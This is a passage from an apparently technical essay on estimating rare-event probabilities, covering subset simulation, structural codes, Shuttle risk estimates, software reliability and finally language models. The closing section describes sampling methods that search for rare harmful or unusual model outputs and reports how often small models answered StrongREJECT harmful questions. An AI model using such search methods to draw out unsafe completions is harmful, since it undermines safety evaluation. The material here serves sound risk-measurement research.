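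Turbulence is a good test of splitting because nobody can follow in detail how the eddies around an object combine to produce an exceptionally large force on it, even though the equations of fluid motion are known. Lestang, Ragone and colleagues (2017), in *Computing return times or return periods with rare event algorithms*, used splitting to estimate how often such extreme drag occurs.

For systems that change over time, the program splits whole trajectories. It ranks them by the highest score each one reaches and discards the lowest. To replace the discarded trajectory, the program copies a survivor up to the moment it first exceeded the discarded one's highest score, then simulates the rest with new random noise. In a chaotic system without noise, a tiny random disturbance at the branching point is enough to make the copy diverge from the original.

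Lestang and colleagues estimated the return time, the average wait until the next extreme, by simulating blocks of time much longer than the system's memory but much shorter than the return time. If extremes occur independently and a block of length T contains one with probability q, the return time is −T/ln(1 − q), or about T/q when q is small. For example, if one 100-second block in a million contains an extreme, the return time is 10⁸ seconds, or about three years. Splitting could reach that extreme through six levels, each reached from the one before with probability 0.1. With 1,000 independent trajectories, this would take at most 550,000 seconds of simulation for an error of 23%, while direct sampling would take nearly two billion seconds for the same error.

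Lestang and colleagues report that their approach reduces the computation needed by several orders of magnitude. Most of the evidence for its accuracy comes from a simple random process with a known answer, and the drag calculation is a short demonstration. They also note that the formula fails for systems with long memory, where one extreme affects the chance of the next.

### A score that misleads

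Subset simulation assumes that the samples closest to failure now are also the ones most likely to lead to it. Breitung constructed cases in which they are not. In the best known, the inputs u₁ and u₂ are standard normal, and the system fails when either of two safety margins reaches zero:

m₁ = 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ beyond it;

m₂ = 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ beyond it.

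Failure therefore means that u₁ exceeds 4 or u₂ exceeds 5, as in the earlier example of an overlooked design point. Almost all of the failure probability comes from u₁ exceeding 4, but m₁ falls slowly at first and steeply near the end, while m₂ falls steeply at first and slowly near the end.

The program keeps the samples whose smaller margin is lowest. If it places its levels exactly where the probability falls by a factor of ten, it keeps the following regions.

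| Smaller margin at most | Probability | Samples kept | Share kept because of u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.685 | 0.1 | u₁ ≥ 1.65 or u₂ ≥ 1.62 | 49% |
| 0.267 | 0.01 | u₁ ≥ 3.73 or u₂ ≥ 2.33 | 1% |
| 0.189 | 0.001 | u₁ ≥ 3.81 or u₂ ≥ 3.11 | 7% |
| 0.111 | 0.0001 | u₁ ≥ 3.89 or u₂ ≥ 3.89 | 50% |
| 0 (failure) | 0.000032 | u₁ ≥ 4 or u₂ ≥ 5 | 99% |

At the second level, the branch that leads to nearly all failures contains only 1% of the probability. With 500 samples per level, 50 survive, and on average only 0.5 of them are on this branch. If none are on it, all the copies descend from samples with high u₂ and move towards u₂ = 5. The estimate is then about a hundredth of the true value, as when FORM finds only the second design point.

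Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran subset simulation 100 times on this problem with 500 samples per level, and 77 runs missed the main failure region. Almost no single run came close to the true failure probability. The average over all 100 was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, not far from the true value, so the 23 runs that found the region must have averaged about 10⁻⁴, three times too high.

Kanjilal and Bect repeated the experiment 10,000 times, keeping a fifth of the samples at each level rather than a tenth. With 1,000 samples per level, or about 8,400 runs of the system, the mean estimate was within 1% of the true value, but the relative error was 192%. Direct sampling with the same number of runs has a relative error of 193%, so splitting gains nothing here, even when many repetitions are averaged. Splitting is also more misleading. A direct sample of that size would usually contain no failures, so the analyst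 could see that it was too small, whereas subset simulation returns a plausible number based on hundreds of failures.

### Other ways to go wrong

Rewriting the score can change subset simulation's answer, a weakness FORM also had until the Hasofer–Lind index removed it. Breitung considers a system that fails if u₁ exceeds 5 or u₂ falls below −4, the second being much likelier. When the score is the smaller of the margins 5 − u₁ and 4 + u₂, subset simulation finds the likelier failure. Breitung then replaces 4 + u₂ with an S-shaped curve that also reaches zero at −4 but is nearly flat around the origin. The failure region is the same, but Breitung reports that the samples now move towards u₁ = 5 and the estimate is about a hundredth of the true value. For this to happen, the curve has to level off at a margin of around 5. The curve Breitung prints levels off at 0.5, which would make the second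 margin the smaller one almost everywhere, so the samples would still move towards u₂ = −4.

The shape of an input's tail can have a similar effect. In another of Breitung's examples, one input follows a normal distribution up to 3.5 and a power law beyond it. The samples near the centre don't reflect the heavy tail, so they move in the direction that would matter if both inputs were entirely normal. In a further example, samples can reach the main failure region only by passing through safer inputs, and the program discards any that start to do so.

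Subset simulation can miss some failure regions without underestimating the failure probability. Breitung ran it 50 times on a problem with four equally near design points. It found all four in nine runs, three in 29, two in 11 and one in the remaining run. Kanjilal and Bect found no underestimate in 10,000 runs on a problem of the same shape, though Breitung had expected the missed points to make the estimates too low. With 500 samples per level, their mean estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, slightly above the reference value of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. When one branch loses all its samples, the program replaces them with copies from the others. Because the four branches are alike, the fraction of samples that reach each later level stays the same. The estimate goes badly wrong when branches that look alike at an early level differ in how often they lead to failure.

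An analyst who suspects a problem can use more samples, but Breitung points out that nothing in the output shows when this is necessary. One suggestion is to plot the estimated probability against the level and look for sudden bends. Breitung replies that the plot doesn't generally reveal the geometry of the failure region, and recommends using subset simulation only when some other method can confirm the result.

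### Keeping several populations alive

Most of the proposed remedies keep the samples from all collecting in one promising region. Kinnear and DiazDelaO's branching subset simulation tests pairs of samples by running the system on the point halfway between them. If the midpoint is safer than both samples, they probably belong to different regions. In Breitung's example, the midpoint (1, 1) has a margin of 0.75, larger than the 0.65 at (2, 0) and the 0.3 at (0, 2), so the test separates those two samples. The program uses many such tests to group the samples, divides the input space between the groups, and continues separately in each part. For the same number of runs, this was more accurate than ordinary subset simulation on Breitung's example. The improvement was smaller when Kinnear and DiazDelaO added 48 irrelevant inputs.

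Kanjilal and Bect's directional method divides the space into sectors around the origin and gives each sector its own levels. With 500 samples per level, ordinary subset simulation had a typical error, measured on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to a factor of about 80. Using two well-chosen sectors reduced the factor to about 3 for nearly the same number of runs. It was still almost 80 with two badly chosen sectors, one of which contained the main failure region and half of the minor one. Kanjilal and Bect suggest that engineers choose the sectors from what they know about how the system fails, but this requires some of the knowledge that splitting was meant to make unnecessary. A default choice, such as one sector for each combination of signs of the inputs, is impractical in high dimensions because a thousand inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

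*Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) describes a later method that doesn't require choosing regions in advance. The method runs many short climbs towards failure, one after another, each from a new random input. It uses the midpoint test to reject samples from regions that earlier climbs have explored, so later climbs have to go elsewhere. It then fits a mixture distribution to the failures found and uses that distribution for importance sampling.

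On Breitung's two-margin example, the new method gave a mean estimate of 3.05 × 10⁻⁵, about 4% too low, with a relative error of 7% after 1,440 runs. A method closely related to subset simulation had a relative error of 280% after 12,500 runs. The new method also worked on the example where samples have to pass through safer inputs, and on versions of both problems with 100 and 300 inputs. Those versions are less demanding than the number of inputs suggests, because each of the two original variables is a scaled sum of 50 or 150 inputs.

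Kinnear and DiazDelaO describe the search as a heuristic, and it isn't guaranteed to find every important region. Each climb still follows the score, so if a small failure region lies among inputs that score no higher than average, only a climb that happens to start beside it will find it.

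## Checking a tail estimate against experience, in structures and in software

Any of the methods described so far can return a precise-looking probability that is wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. If the true value is 10⁻⁹, analysts can't discover the error by waiting for the event, so they have to rely on indirect checks.

### Checks that don't need the event itself

One check is to lower the threshold until direct sampling can reach the event, then compare the estimate with the sampling result. Repeating this at several thresholds is worthwhile because an approximation, such as the bell curve for the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, can be excellent at one threshold and useless further out.

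| Event | Exact probability | Bell curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60 heads | 2.84% | 2.87% | 1.01 |
| At least 70 heads | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 |
| At least 80 heads | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.3 |
| At least 90 heads | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 91 |

Ten million direct samples would include about 390 with at least 70 heads, enough to measure that probability to within about 5% and to show that the bell curve's estimate is 22% too high. A reference value based on only four events has a sampling error of 50%. This problem also affects tests on language models.

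This check can miss a mechanism that matters only far out in the tail. The one-in-a-million defective batch of coins described earlier makes 90 or more heads about forty billion times as likely, but it raises the probability of 70 or more heads by only 2.5%, an increase too small to detect with ten million samples.

Agreement between two methods is good evidence if the methods would fail in different ways. Umbrella sampling depends on the choice of a coarse variable and direct simulation does not, so their agreement on crystal nucleation supports both, even though the gap between simulated and laboratory rates is still disputed. But on Breitung's two-margin problem, a FORM search that stops at the farther design point agrees with most runs of subset simulation on a value about a hundred times too low.

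When a system fails only if several parts fail together, engineers can also test each part and multiply the failure rates. As in the Alignment Research Center's example of three conditions, this gives the correct rate for the whole system only if the parts fail independently, and engineers cannot check that by testing each part alone.

### Notional probabilities in structural design

The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, set a target reliability index of β = 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings. The corresponding failure probability is Φ(−3.8), or about 7 × 10⁻⁵. Engineers call such values notional, because they don't expect seven in every 100,000 buildings to fail in 50 years.

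One reason is that the calculation leaves out mistakes. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety publishes model rules for reliability calculations. Its *Target Reliability* applies its targets to structures "as designed (not as built)" and excludes failures due to human error or ignorance. It assumes that separate quality checks on design and construction will prevent gross errors.

The probability also depends on agreed inputs. JCSS's *Reliability* tells engineers to calculate it with standardised distribution types. *Reliability Requirements* therefore treats calculated risk as a comparative measure that depends on the analysis and its assumptions, and warns against reading it as a property of the physical structure. JCSS and the Eurocode also give different targets for an ordinary office or apartment building. JCSS suggests a yearly reliability index of 4.2, which corresponds to a failure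 probability of about 10⁻⁵, while the Eurocode value for one year is 4.7, or about 10⁻⁶.

Omitting human error may matter more than any of this. Thorburn and MacArthur argue that gross errors in design or construction are the greatest risk to public safety, and that too much attention to safety factors disguises this risk. Suppose one building in a hundred contains an error that gives it a 5% chance of collapse over 50 years. Errors then contribute 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the average probability of collapse, seven times the Eurocode target. Cutting every design's calculated probability of collapse tenfold would reduce the total by only about 11%.

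Collapse records are also hard to use as a check because they can include failures from causes the calculation leaves out, such as human error. At the Eurocode's yearly target, a million buildings should produce about one failure a year. If records showed ten, and investigators traced nine of them to human error, the calculation could be right about the causes it covers and still give only a tenth of the real risk. A fair comparison needs the cause of each collapse as well as the total number. JCSS describes its targets as compatible with statistical observations, but with so few relevant failures, quite different targets could be compatible too. According to *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, some engineers have come to believe that absolute safety is possible because safety factors are high and there is little information about how structures actually behave.

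### Calibration to past practice

Most designers use partial factors and never calculate a failure probability. They multiply the load by one factor, divide the strength by another, and check that the reduced strength still exceeds the increased load. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, distinguishes this approach from more advanced probabilistic methods.

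Writers of structural codes can choose these factors by calibration. They take a range of typical structures designed under the existing rules, which have an acceptable record, and calculate β for each with the standardised distributions. They set a representative β as the target, then adjust the new factors until designs under the new rules have a β close to it. If an assumed distribution has the wrong tail, the error affects both the target and the new designs, and much of it cancels out.

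The match is only approximate. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) calculated reliability indices for structural members designed with the factors that different countries had chosen for the Eurocodes. The indices ranged from 2.9 (a failure probability of about 2 × 10⁻³) for a composite slab in Latvia to 6.8 (about 5 × 10⁻¹²) for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. The JRC still considered the overall level of reliability good, and noted that a whole structure is normally more reliable than one of its members.

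Tail estimates can rank designs correctly even when their absolute probabilities are wrong. For the earlier member, whose load has mean 100 and standard deviation 15, we can see this by comparing three designs under the two load distributions.

| Design | Mean strength | Standard deviation of strength | Failure probability, normal load | Failure probability, Gumbel load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 20 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
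| Stronger | 220 | 20 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| More uniform but weaker | 180 | 10 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The stronger design is safer than the original whether the load follows a normal or a Gumbel distribution, although its estimated failure probability differs between the two by a factor of about a hundred. But the more uniform design is seven times safer than the original if the load is normal and almost twice as likely to fail if the load is Gumbel. With a Gumbel load, failures come mainly from exceptionally heavy loads, and higher average strength protects against these better than uniformity does. Notional probabilities are therefore most reliable for comparing designs that differ in only one respect, such as the amount of steel. They can mislead when one design reduces the uncertainty in strength and another increases the margin against heavy loads.

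### The Space Shuttle estimates

Calibration needs a long record of similar structures, which the Space Shuttle did not have. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of Challenger and its crew in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the probability of losing a Shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower. At 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

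Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of 24 safe flights is 79% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 and 99.98% if it is 1 in 100,000, so the earlier successes gave little reason to prefer either estimate. The record of solid-fuel rockets was better evidence. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

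NASA officials replied that those flights carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. The manufacturer's engineers put the probability of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and NASA management at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. At 500 seconds per mission, that gives a probability of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known but unsolved problems.

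He attributed part of the difficulty to how NASA had developed the engine. Aircraft engine makers usually test materials first, then parts such as bearings, and then the whole engine, so they find most faults cheaply and learn how each part fails. NASA had designed and assembled the Shuttle engine all at once, so when turbine blades cracked, engineers had to find the cause on complete engines, at great expense.

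The managers also misread near failures. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-ring seals in the booster joints. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and the managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that the design had failed. The managers also relied on an erosion formula fitted to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice the fitted value and others half, and the strength of the gas jet depended on unpredictable holes in the joint putty.

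The Shuttle flew 135 missions, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. If the chance of loss had been 1 in 100,000 per mission, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, the expected number of losses is 1.35.

### Software that would take 100,000 years to test

For software, many engineers declined to give such probabilities. The most widely quoted requirement in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure condition per 10⁹ hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But they object that nobody can show that complex software meets it.

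At this rate, the average wait for the first failure is 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. Observing one failure would then take on average 114,000 years with ten copies of the system running in parallel, or 114 years with ten thousand, and one failure is too few for a precise estimate.

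A test without failures is also informative, and Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to work out how much. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of a further t hours without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a one in a thousand chance of running for another million. An observer must see 10⁹ failure-free hours before the program has an even chance of running for another 10⁹. An observer with favourable prior beliefs needs less testing, but most of the confidence then comes from those beliefs.

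Other engineers get around this limit by assuming continuity. A beam that holds twice its expected load will almost certainly hold the expected load. FORM extends a failure boundary from its nearest point, and splitting relies on a score that rises as the system nears failure. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software lacks this continuity. Programs fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and there is no identifiable stress that testers could increase. For example, a program may handle the inputs 4,999 and 5,001 correctly but crash on 5,000.

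Testers normally repair each fault they find, so the failure rate falls as testing continues. Reliability growth models fit a curve to this improvement and extrapolate it. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first and leave the rarer ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

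Butler and Finelli show that even a perfect reliability growth curve would not help. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of one program's failure rate as its faults were removed, and assumed the line continued indefinitely. To meet their requirement, testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

### Independent programs that failed together

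The estimated reliability of redundant software depends heavily on whether its programs fail independently. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each of three programs fails on one execution in a million, and they fail independently, at least two fail together with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹². Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one execution per second, the system fails within an hour with a probability of about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, the same individual failure rates are consistent with any hourly probability up to about 10⁻².

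*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

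Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. But the programs failed together far more often than if their failures had been independent. The table compares the observed failures with those expected under independence, calculated from the programs' individual failure rates. A three-program system counts as failing when at least two of its programs fail.

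| | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | about 126 |
| Cases on which at least three programs failed | 704 | about 0.5 |
| Average failure probability of one program | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Average failure probability of three programs voting | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Voting still helped, since the average three-program system was 19 times as reliable as the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been more than 600 times as reliable. The error from assuming independence also grew for rarer events, from a factor of ten for at least two programs failing together to more than a thousand for at least three.

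As far as Knight and Leveson could tell, the common faults did not come from copying, and programs from both universities shared them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees.

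Littlewood and Strigini give a general explanation. Some inputs are harder than others, so programs can fail together even if their authors never influence each other. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. One program fails with probability E[θ], but two fail together with probability

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Suppose one input in a thousand is hard enough that 70% of programs fail on it, and no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails with probability 7 × 10⁻⁴, as in the experiment, and two programs fail together with probability 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the probability if they failed independently.

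Knight and Leveson acknowledge that they studied only one application and that the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines). They do not conclude that N-version programming is useless. Butler and Finelli see a more basic problem: such experiments can refute independence but never establish it for very reliable programs. Suppose each version fails once in 10⁵ hours and two fail together once in 10⁷ hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failures. Engineers might then conclude that the versions fail independently and estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 300 times too low.

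The cost of writing many versions also used to limit this approach. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models can write the versions cheaply. This makes larger experiments possible, but some inputs are still harder than others.

### What engineers claimed instead

The committee behind the avionics software standard DO-178B gave no number, because it concluded that available methods did not justify enough confidence in such probabilities. It set out good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice falls far short of demonstrating the required reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that another standard, IEC 61508, strongly recommends statistical testing at its highest safety level, while recognising that such tests can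 hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Designers can also avoid depending on such a claim. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, engineers were to assume that safety-critical software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems, which encouraged them to add separate safety systems. Later designs did not always follow this approach. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail at most once in 10⁹ demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B 20 years earlier.

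In their 2011 article, they also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers now allow far more simulated testing. Butler and Finelli had already calculated that a system with only one input a day could be tested to their standard in 1.3 years, if each test took a tenth of a second. But flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, and each test needs a trustworthy way to decide whether the output is correct. Littlewood and Strigini think doubts about that judgement matter more as the number of tests grows.

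*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) argues that developers should produce direct evidence that their software is dependable, so that confidence doesn't rest on the development process. A mathematical proof is one possible kind, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody records how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

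They suggest treating such evidence as support for the claim that a program has no faults at all, rather than for a particular failure rate. Combined with testing, this can give a conservative Bayesian estimate. Let θ now be the analyst's prior probability that the program is perfect. If it isn't, it fails on each demand with some unknown probability q. After n demands without failure, the probability that the next one fails is

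(1 − θ) q(1 − q)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ].

To be conservative, the analyst uses the value of q that makes this largest, which is close to 1/n. The result is at most about (1 − θ)/(θen), where e ≈ 2.718. With θ = 0.9 and a million failure-free demands, the bound is 4 × 10⁻⁸, compared with about 10⁻⁶ for an observer with no prior knowledge. The prior belief makes the estimate 25 times lower, so the belief needs good evidence of its own.

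Perfection is implausible for a language model that draws its tokens at random, because nearly every output has some probability. The analyst could instead start from 90% confidence that the failure probability is below some small value ε. A million failure-free runs would then support a bound of about ε + 4 × 10⁻⁸, but they would not help justify an ε much smaller than 10⁻⁶. Retraining adds a problem that Littlewood and Strigini describe for repairs to ordinary software. A change may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, so the earlier failure-free runs no longer support the same claim.

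## Searching a language model for rare outputs

Littlewood and Strigini objected that testers of ordinary software have no stress to increase, so they cannot tell when it is close to failing. A neural network usually does provide a measure of how close it is to failing, because it computes a score for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues used these scores in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2019), an early application of splitting to neural networks. They added random noise of limited size to the pixels of an image that a classifier labelled correctly, and estimated how likely the noise was to change the label. Their score function was the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one, so the label changes when the function reaches zero. They used adaptive multilevel splitting to move a population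 of noisy images towards that threshold.

The usual alternative was formal verification, which tries to prove that no noise within the limit can change the label. It gives the same result whether the classifier mislabels one noisy image in ten or one in 10²⁰, and the proofs take too much computation for large networks. Webb and colleagues matched the results of formal verification on benchmark problems, estimated the failure probability as well, and applied their method to larger networks. But when their search found no misclassified image, they could estimate that failures were extremely rare but not prove that there were none.

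### Random prompts and random completions

A classifier gives the same image the same label every time, so all the randomness in that experiment came from the input. A language model's output usually has a second source of randomness, because the surrounding software draws each token at random. Let p(c) be the probability that the model responds harmfully to a prompt c. The overall rate of harmful responses is the average of p(c) over the prompts that users send.

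If the software always picks the token with the highest logit, the probability p(c) that prompt c produces the rare output is either 0 or 1, and only the choice of prompt is random. If it draws tokens at random, p(c) can take any value in between, and researchers can study it for a single prompt. Understanding the randomness in the tokens doesn't help with the randomness in the choice of prompt, or vice versa. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has a 10% chance of producing a harmful response and every other prompt has a chance of 10⁻⁷. The overall rate is then about 10⁻⁵, and 99% of it comes from the rare prompts. An analyst who measured p(c) perfectly for a hundred randomly chosen prompts would almost certainly report 10⁻⁷.

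### Rare inputs to a deterministic model

Wu and Hilton studied only random inputs. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a given target token would get the highest logit. They defined eight input distributions, most of which draw each token independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, and another produces sequences of tokens from Python code in which the last token is always a colon. For each distribution they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

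The reference values came from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each estimation method was limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. In that many calls, direct sampling would produce the most common targets 0.66 times on average and the rarest 0.00007 times.

Their first importance sampler treats every position in the input separately. It measures how steeply the target's logit rises as the token at position i changes towards each alternative t, and averages these slopes over many inputs to get a score sᵢ(t). It then draws the token at that position from

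qᵢ(t) ∝ pᵢ(t) exp(sᵢ(t)/T),

where pᵢ is the true distribution and T sets the strength of the tilt. Because the positions stay independent, a sample's weight is a product of simple ratios that the program can calculate exactly.

This works well only if each token contributes independently to the target's logit. Suppose the model outputs the target when two positions hold the same token. If each position is equally likely to hold any of 1,000 tokens, this happens for one input in a thousand. A sampler that draws the two positions independently can make matches common only by favouring a few tokens in both positions. If it favours only one token, it finds a region with a probability of one in a million and will usually miss the other 999 matching pairs.

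The second sampler instead tilts the distribution over whole inputs, giving each input x a probability proportional to p(x) exp(g(x)/T), where g is the target's logit minus the highest logit of any token. This is importance sampling along a coarse variable, as in the simulations of freezing liquids. The sampler uses a Metropolis–Hastings random walk that changes one token at a time and follows the slopes of g to propose promising replacements. The walk can find combinations of tokens that work together, but successive samples resemble each other, so it gets less information from each model call.

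Wu and Hilton found that the first sampler did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. They suggest that larger models are harder to approximate by a linear function and respond more to particular combinations of tokens. Both samplers beat direct sampling, and they generally beat the two tested methods that model the network's activations instead of searching for inputs.

Both samplers have to find at least one input that produces the target. If they find none, they return an estimate of zero, just as direct sampling does. Wu and Hilton scored the methods with the Itakura–Saito loss,

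p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the reference probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. They therefore passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve that raised the zeros to a small positive value. The curve made the comparison possible, but an analyst with a new model and no reference values could not fit one.

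The reference values are uncertain for the rarest targets. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ is expected to be the model's output for about four of 2³² inputs, which gives a relative error of nearly 50%. At 10⁻⁵, the expected count is about 43,000 and the error is half a percent. The benchmark can therefore detect a tenfold error in a method's estimate at 10⁻⁹, but it can't confirm that the estimate is accurate to within 20%.

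### Rare completions by transition path sampling

When the prompt is fixed, only the completion is random, and the analyst knows its distribution exactly. The model computes a probability for each token as it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the completion. Physicists usually have less information, because they know the probability of a molecular arrangement only up to an unknown constant. But the analyst still does not know which of the vast number of possible completions have the rare property.

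A completion grows one token at a time, much as a trajectory in a molecular simulation grows one time step at a time. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, therefore treated it as a trajectory. They are physicists at the University of Nottingham, and they applied transition path sampling to TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The program cuts the current story at a random point, keeps the text before the cut, and has the model write a new ending. It accepts the new story with probability

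min(1, exp(k(g_new − g_old))),

where g is the score and k the strength of the tilt. The model's own probabilities cancel out because the model itself wrote the ending. With k = 0, the program accepts every story, and larger values of k favour higher scores.

One of their two scores was the logarithm of the completion's probability. The other was the automated readability index, which estimates the reading age a text requires:

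4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

An index of 1 corresponds to a child of five or six, and 14 to a university student. A high index is a harmless stand-in for unwanted behaviour, since training should have made high indices rare.

All the main results use one prompt, the opening of a story about a rhinoceros, and completions of 100 tokens. For each score, Dorman and colleagues ran chains at ten strengths of tilt in each direction, increasing the strength step by step so that each stage started near its target. They discarded the first tenth of each chain and all samples from any strength at which parallel chains had not settled on similar averages. They then used MBAR, the reweighting method that physicists use to join umbrella sampling windows, to combine the remaining samples with 200,000 direct ones.

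This took about 400 million tokens per score. For comparison, Dorman and colleagues used a similar number for direct sampling, which produced about 4.2 million completions, too few to measure probabilities much below 10⁻⁶. The tilted samples let them estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller and reached readability scores well beyond the range of the training stories. With four other prompts, the tilted samples reached further into the tails than direct sampling in every case but one.

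No independent measurement exists that far into the tail, so the only evidence for these estimates comes from the sampling itself. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains, some of the tail estimates changed by nearly their full value. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, and that running longer chains would improve them more than running more chains.

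In one sampled completion with a very high readability index, the rhinoceros has a friend called Trurururu, and the text soon becomes the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. The formula counts an unbroken string as a single word. In a text of 60 four-letter words, replacing one word with a string of 100 letters raises the index by about 7.5, enough to move a story for young children most of the way to a university text. The calculation correctly counts such text because its index is high, even though it isn't advanced prose. The model also gave many of the completions with very high indices surprisingly high probabilities. Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model repeats itself outside the range of its training data, and that a simple limit on repeated tokens could filter out such text.

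The sampler also got stuck on repetitive text. Once a strongly tilted chain reached a long run of "ru", the program rejected almost every new ending because it scored lower. To change the beginning of a story, the program has to cut near the start, which it rarely does, and then replace nearly all of the text that produced the high score. The beginnings therefore change very slowly, like the hidden slow variables in umbrella sampling. Dorman and colleagues propose letting chains with different tilts exchange stories, or using models that can rewrite the middle of a text.

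Dorman and colleagues also warn that the method does not work directly on a yes-or-no property, such as whether a response is unsafe. As with splitting, when all safe responses score alike, nothing guides the search towards unsafe ones. They recommend tilting by a smoother quantity that correlates with the property, such as a count of suspicious words. They did not test this on a safety property, and the "ru" stories show that the choice of score can strongly affect what the sampler finds.

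### Rare completions from a steered model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues studied safety properties in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They began with direct sampling, asking five small open models 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. Another model judged the responses. For each question, the table compares the single response produced by always choosing the most probable token with 10,000 randomly sampled responses.

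| Model | Questions with a harmful single response | Questions with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

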